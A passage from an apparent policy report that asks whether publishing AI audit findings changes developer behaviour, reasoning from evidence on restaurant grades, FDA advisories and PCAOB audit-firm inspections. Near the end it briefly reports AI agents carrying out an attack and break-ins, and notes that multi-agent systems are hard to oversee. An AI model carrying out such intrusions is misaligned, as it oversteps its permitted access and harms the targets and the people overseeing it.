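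In the working-paper version, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those neighboring counties and found the same apparent benefit. They also criticized the original study for omitting the most common foodborne germ after salmonella. A few outbreaks caused most of the hospitalizations, so chance variation could easily look like an effect in a study covering only a few years. Better methods avoided this error but could not reliably detect even a large benefit.

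In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion. They still found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. The comparison within Southern California is more convincing because those counties had the same outbreak. The evidence therefore does not show that the grades prevented illness, although they may have prevented some.

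The dispute over illness doesn't settle whether grades changed what restaurants and customers did. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the program began to 83% by 2003. Some kitchens probably became cleaner, but inspectors may also have graded more generously once a B in the window could drive customers away.

A later study in San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure*, tested the effect of showing customers hygiene scores while they chose where to eat. The researchers worked with the city and the review website Yelp to post the scores online. Signs that users intended to buy fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent "hygiene alert" on the worst restaurants reduced these signs by another 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which is evidence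 that publicity can lead the companies named to improve.

An AI audit report would be much harder to use than the Yelp scores that help diners choose between nearby restaurants. A hospital comparing two models might have to read two long reports by auditors who used different grading scales. Customers may ignore the results unless regulators make them easy to compare.

### Share prices after bad news from the FDA

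Investors can respond within days. *The Effect of FDA Advisories on Branded Pharmaceutical Firms' Valuations*, an event study, compared companies' share prices after FDA advisories about the safety or effectiveness of their medicines with the prices expected without the advisories. The shares fell by an average of 3% in three days and 11% in five.

Tipton (2009), in *Essays on Deceptive Marketing Strategies*, found that drug companies lost an average of about 1% of their stock market value when their deceptive marketing was exposed. The loss was $86 million for the median company, although the exposure itself cost the companies nothing directly.

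Neither study measured the effect of a warning letter about conditions in a factory. A safety advisory can reduce a drug's sales at once, so it may well affect share prices more than a letter about one of a company's many plants. The FDA also published its letter to the Tianjin company well after blocking the company's products, and investors in a similar company might have reacted to the block instead. A falling share price gives managers a reason to fix problems, especially if they own shares, but it doesn't show that they fixed any.

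### How the US inspects audit firms

Inspections of financial audit firms are a closer parallel to AI auditing, because inspectors judge records and procedures instead of a physical product. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits and the firm's quality control system, which is meant to keep all its audits up to standard.

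Part I of the inspection report is public. It describes audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, but it does not name the clients. Part II contains criticisms of quality control, and Congress required the PCAOB to keep these private at first. If the firm deals with a criticism within 12 months, the public never sees it. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) sets out the steps:

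1. The firm has 12 months from the date of the report to show what it has done.
2. Inspection staff examine whether the firm has really changed something, whether the change addresses the criticism, and whether it works or is likely to.
3. The board decides whether the firm has dealt with each criticism.
4. A firm that loses can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review the decision within 30 days.
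5. Unless the SEC overturns the decision, the PCAOB publishes the criticism.

The PCAOB also keeps a public list of firms that failed, according to the PCAOB's *Remediation* page.

A criticism can stay private without proof that the problem has gone away. A firm doesn't always have to finish its repairs within the year, and "reasonable progress" can be enough if the work could not have been done faster. Staff expect more when the same criticism keeps coming up, and may not accept training alone. But a strong effort can count in a firm's favor even when later inspections find the same type of fault again.

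### What clients and investors did with the reports

The early public reports had little visible effect on clients. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, examined 545 PCAOB reports, which listed 731 weaknesses. Audit firms did not lose market share after reports with more weaknesses or gain it after clean ones.

Clients had paid more attention to the older system of peer review, in which audit firms inspected one another. Peer reviewers were less independent than PCAOB inspectors, but they published their criticisms of quality control and gave each firm an overall opinion. The public part of a PCAOB report contained neither, and Lennox and Pittman concluded that this was why clients found the reports uninformative.

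Buslepp, DeLisle and Victoravich (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no evidence that clients reacted when the PCAOB published Part II. Firms had already lost market share by then. Those with faults in how they performed audits lost it after Part I came out, and those with management faults lost it after the 12-month repair period but before publication.

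Clients apparently knew or guessed what Part II contained, which suggests that confidentiality hid the criticisms from the general public better than from the people choosing an auditor. Something similar could happen with AI. A bank spending millions on a model could demand to see the full audit report under a confidentiality agreement, while a small clinic would have to rely on the public summary.

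In a more recent example, the PCAOB published quality-control criticisms of KPMG in January 2019, taken from the firm's 2014 and 2015 inspection reports. In a conference paper, Mullinnix, Cao and colleagues found a greater risk that clients would leave KPMG, and higher audit costs for those that stayed. Yet they found no significant difference in quality between KPMG's individual audits and those of the other three largest firms during the years in question. Criticism of a company's procedures can be fair even if the procedures have not yet caused measurable harm.

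The threat of publication may have improved audits. *No news is bad news* (Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau, 2018; not the Johnson of the workplace study) examined the firms that the PCAOB inspected every year between 2007 and 2015. After the 12-month period ended, these firms' fees eventually fell, a sign of a weaker reputation, while the quality of their clients' financial reports rose. However, the PCAOB had also become more confrontational around 2007, so the deadline may not explain all of the improvement. Part II reports also came out one to four years later than expected, which would have weakened the threat.

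*Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) used 158 published reports from 2004 to 2012 and found that the number of criticisms affected whether small audit firms gave up their PCAOB registration. If the firms that left did poor work, their exit was good for investors. In a market with only a few qualified AI auditors, a regulator would want to know whether published criticism was driving out bad auditors or merely cautious ones.

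Investors respond when they can tell which company a finding concerns. In the PCAOB working paper *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues studied audit firms with so few clients that readers could link an inspection result to a particular company. Shares in those companies rose after clean results and fell after bad ones. Share prices did not respond when investors could not make the link. An AI audit that reports a fault in an unnamed model would probably have as little effect on the developer's customers.

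### Testing the case for privacy

One argument for keeping findings private is that readers will misunderstand them. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the CAQ, which speaks for US audit firms, says 80% of investors agreed that performance figures without enough context are inadequate for judging a firm or an audit. The PCAOB's 2026 account of its inspection procedures similarly warns readers not to assume that a faulty audit means the PCAOB also found a problem with quality control.

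In the early studies, clients mostly ignored the reports, though they had made more use of the earlier, fuller peer reviews. This suggests that an AI auditor should give readers more context, such as an overall grade and an explanation of how serious each failure was. The warning that clients might leave firms over a handful of bad audits is still fair, but these studies did not find that happening.

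Keeping findings private may also reduce arguments over wording, because published criticism can be expensive for the firm. The University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research showing that reports of deficient audits lead to more lawsuits against the auditor. The suits follow an event such as a client's bankruptcy, when lawyers can use the report as evidence of past failures. Lundstrom, one of the researchers, noted that the fear of lawsuits gives firms a reason to do good audits.

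An AI developer would have the same reason to dispute a sentence that might later appear in court. But keeping part of a report private doesn't prevent disputes over the rest. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge the PCAOB's draft, and in July 2026 a large law firm wrote that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings. These disputes are also private, so the public can't tell which findings the firms got removed.

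The argument about candor is plausible but harder to test. A manager might explain the real cause of a failure more freely if the explanation won't appear online, but none of these studies measured that. The private section does appear to contain useful material. *The Economic Consequences of Audit Firms' Quality Control System Deficiencies* used PCAOB data to show that firms with more quality-control deficiencies tended to do worse audits. This supports taking the private criticisms seriously, but it also means the public is missing information it could use.

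The evidence supports publishing an AI developer's overall grade promptly, even if some details stay private while the developer fixes problems. Customers would then have the kind of summary that peer review used to give, and employees could still describe a weakness to the auditor without everything they say becoming public.

### What has happened after adverse reports on AI

Nobody can measure how customers respond to a compulsory audit of a frontier developer until the first Illinois audit reports are published. DLA Piper says it remains to be seen whether the reports will affect vendors and customers that offer tools built on the audited models.

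Some voluntary reviews have already produced unfavorable findings. After the report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed to admit more assessors, and governments took or prepared legal action against the company. This suggests that a serious incident can change how governments and a developer behave, but it is unclear how much the published report contributed, because the attack itself would have put OpenAI under pressure. Anthropic also promised to admit evaluators, but its own agents had carried out break-ins too, so its promise is not clear evidence that it learned from the report about OpenAI.

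The effect on public trust is even less clear. Mother Jones wrote in November of "plummeting approval" of OpenAI's technology but gave no figures. Even if a good poll showed a fall, researchers would have to separate the effect of the report from that of the attack and the other incidents that year.

The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, would be a useful test case because it was an official assessment of a named company. A researcher could compare how use of DeepSeek's models changed after publication with how use changed for similar models that the government had not criticized. A simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading because some governments had already restricted DeepSeek over data security, and people can run copies of its models without appearing in its sales figures.

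Better evidence would come from decisions that cost money. Researchers could check whether large customers renewed their contracts, whether insurers raised premiums or excluded certain AI risks, and whether investors demanded better terms. They would also need a comparison group, like Johnson's workplaces just below the OSHA cutoff. Without such data, any claim that published assessments increase or reduce trust in AI developers is a guess.

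### When a clean report misleads

Readers can also trust a report too much. In December 2001, the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche gave its competitor Arthur Andersen a clean peer review. Shortly afterward, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents from its audit of the energy company Enron. Lennox and Pittman explain that the clean review helped persuade lawmakers to replace peer review with independent inspections for public-company audits.

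The peer-review system let a firm choose its own reviewer, much as an Illinois developer will choose its auditor. Lennox and Pittman found that firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after an unfavorable opinion. A series of clean reports from a new reviewer could mean that the firm had improved or had found a less demanding reviewer. AI audit reports should say how long the auditor has worked for the developer and who did the previous audit, so that readers can at least notice a suspicious change.

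An official inspector can also become too friendly with the firms it inspects. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) examines a sudden improvement in the inspection results of the four largest US audit firms. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

| Inspection year | Four largest firms | Ernst & Young alone |
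|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

The author calculates that chance would produce such a large fall for the four firms in 2025 only about one time in 14,000. The firms may have become much better at auditing. But the SEC had also replaced most of the PCAOB's board, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Unlike the year before, the PCAOB published no study to explain the improvement. The author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some findings but admits this is speculation. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the draft reports and the firms' objections are confidential.

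The PCAOB's new board plans to focus on firms' overall quality control instead of faults in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This could uncover deeper problems, but it could also leave the public with less to read, because the part of the report that criticizes quality control is private at first.

A clean result may also reflect only how the company behaved when it expected an inspection. *The impact of the PCAOB triennial inspection process* (Abbott and Buslepp, 2021) found evidence that audit firms the PCAOB inspects every three years put more effort into their audits in inspection years and let quality slip in between. Yearly AI audits should reduce this problem, but a developer could still be more careful in the weeks it expects the auditor to examine. Auditors could make this harder by sampling records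 from unpredictable dates throughout the year.

Scope also limits what customers can learn from published findings. After the PCAOB took over oversight of public-company audits, peer reviewers concentrated on audits of private companies. Public companies then paid less attention to peer review reports, because they understood that a good review was no longer much evidence of the quality of the work they were buying. A customer reading an Illinois audit may not realize that "substantially complied" refers partly to rules the developer wrote for itself, or that the auditor may never have tested the model.

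Even an auditor with full access may lack the methods to detect some dangers. Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, said afterward that there was a lack of good ways to understand and oversee AI agents that work together, according to Mother Jones. If an auditor found no problem in such a system, that would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

An auditor can prevent some of these misunderstandings by writing on the first page of the report, for example, "The developer followed its own rules in the records we sampled. We did not assess whether those rules are strict enough, and we did not test the model." A buyer who needed to know whether the model was safe would then know to ask for an evaluation as well.
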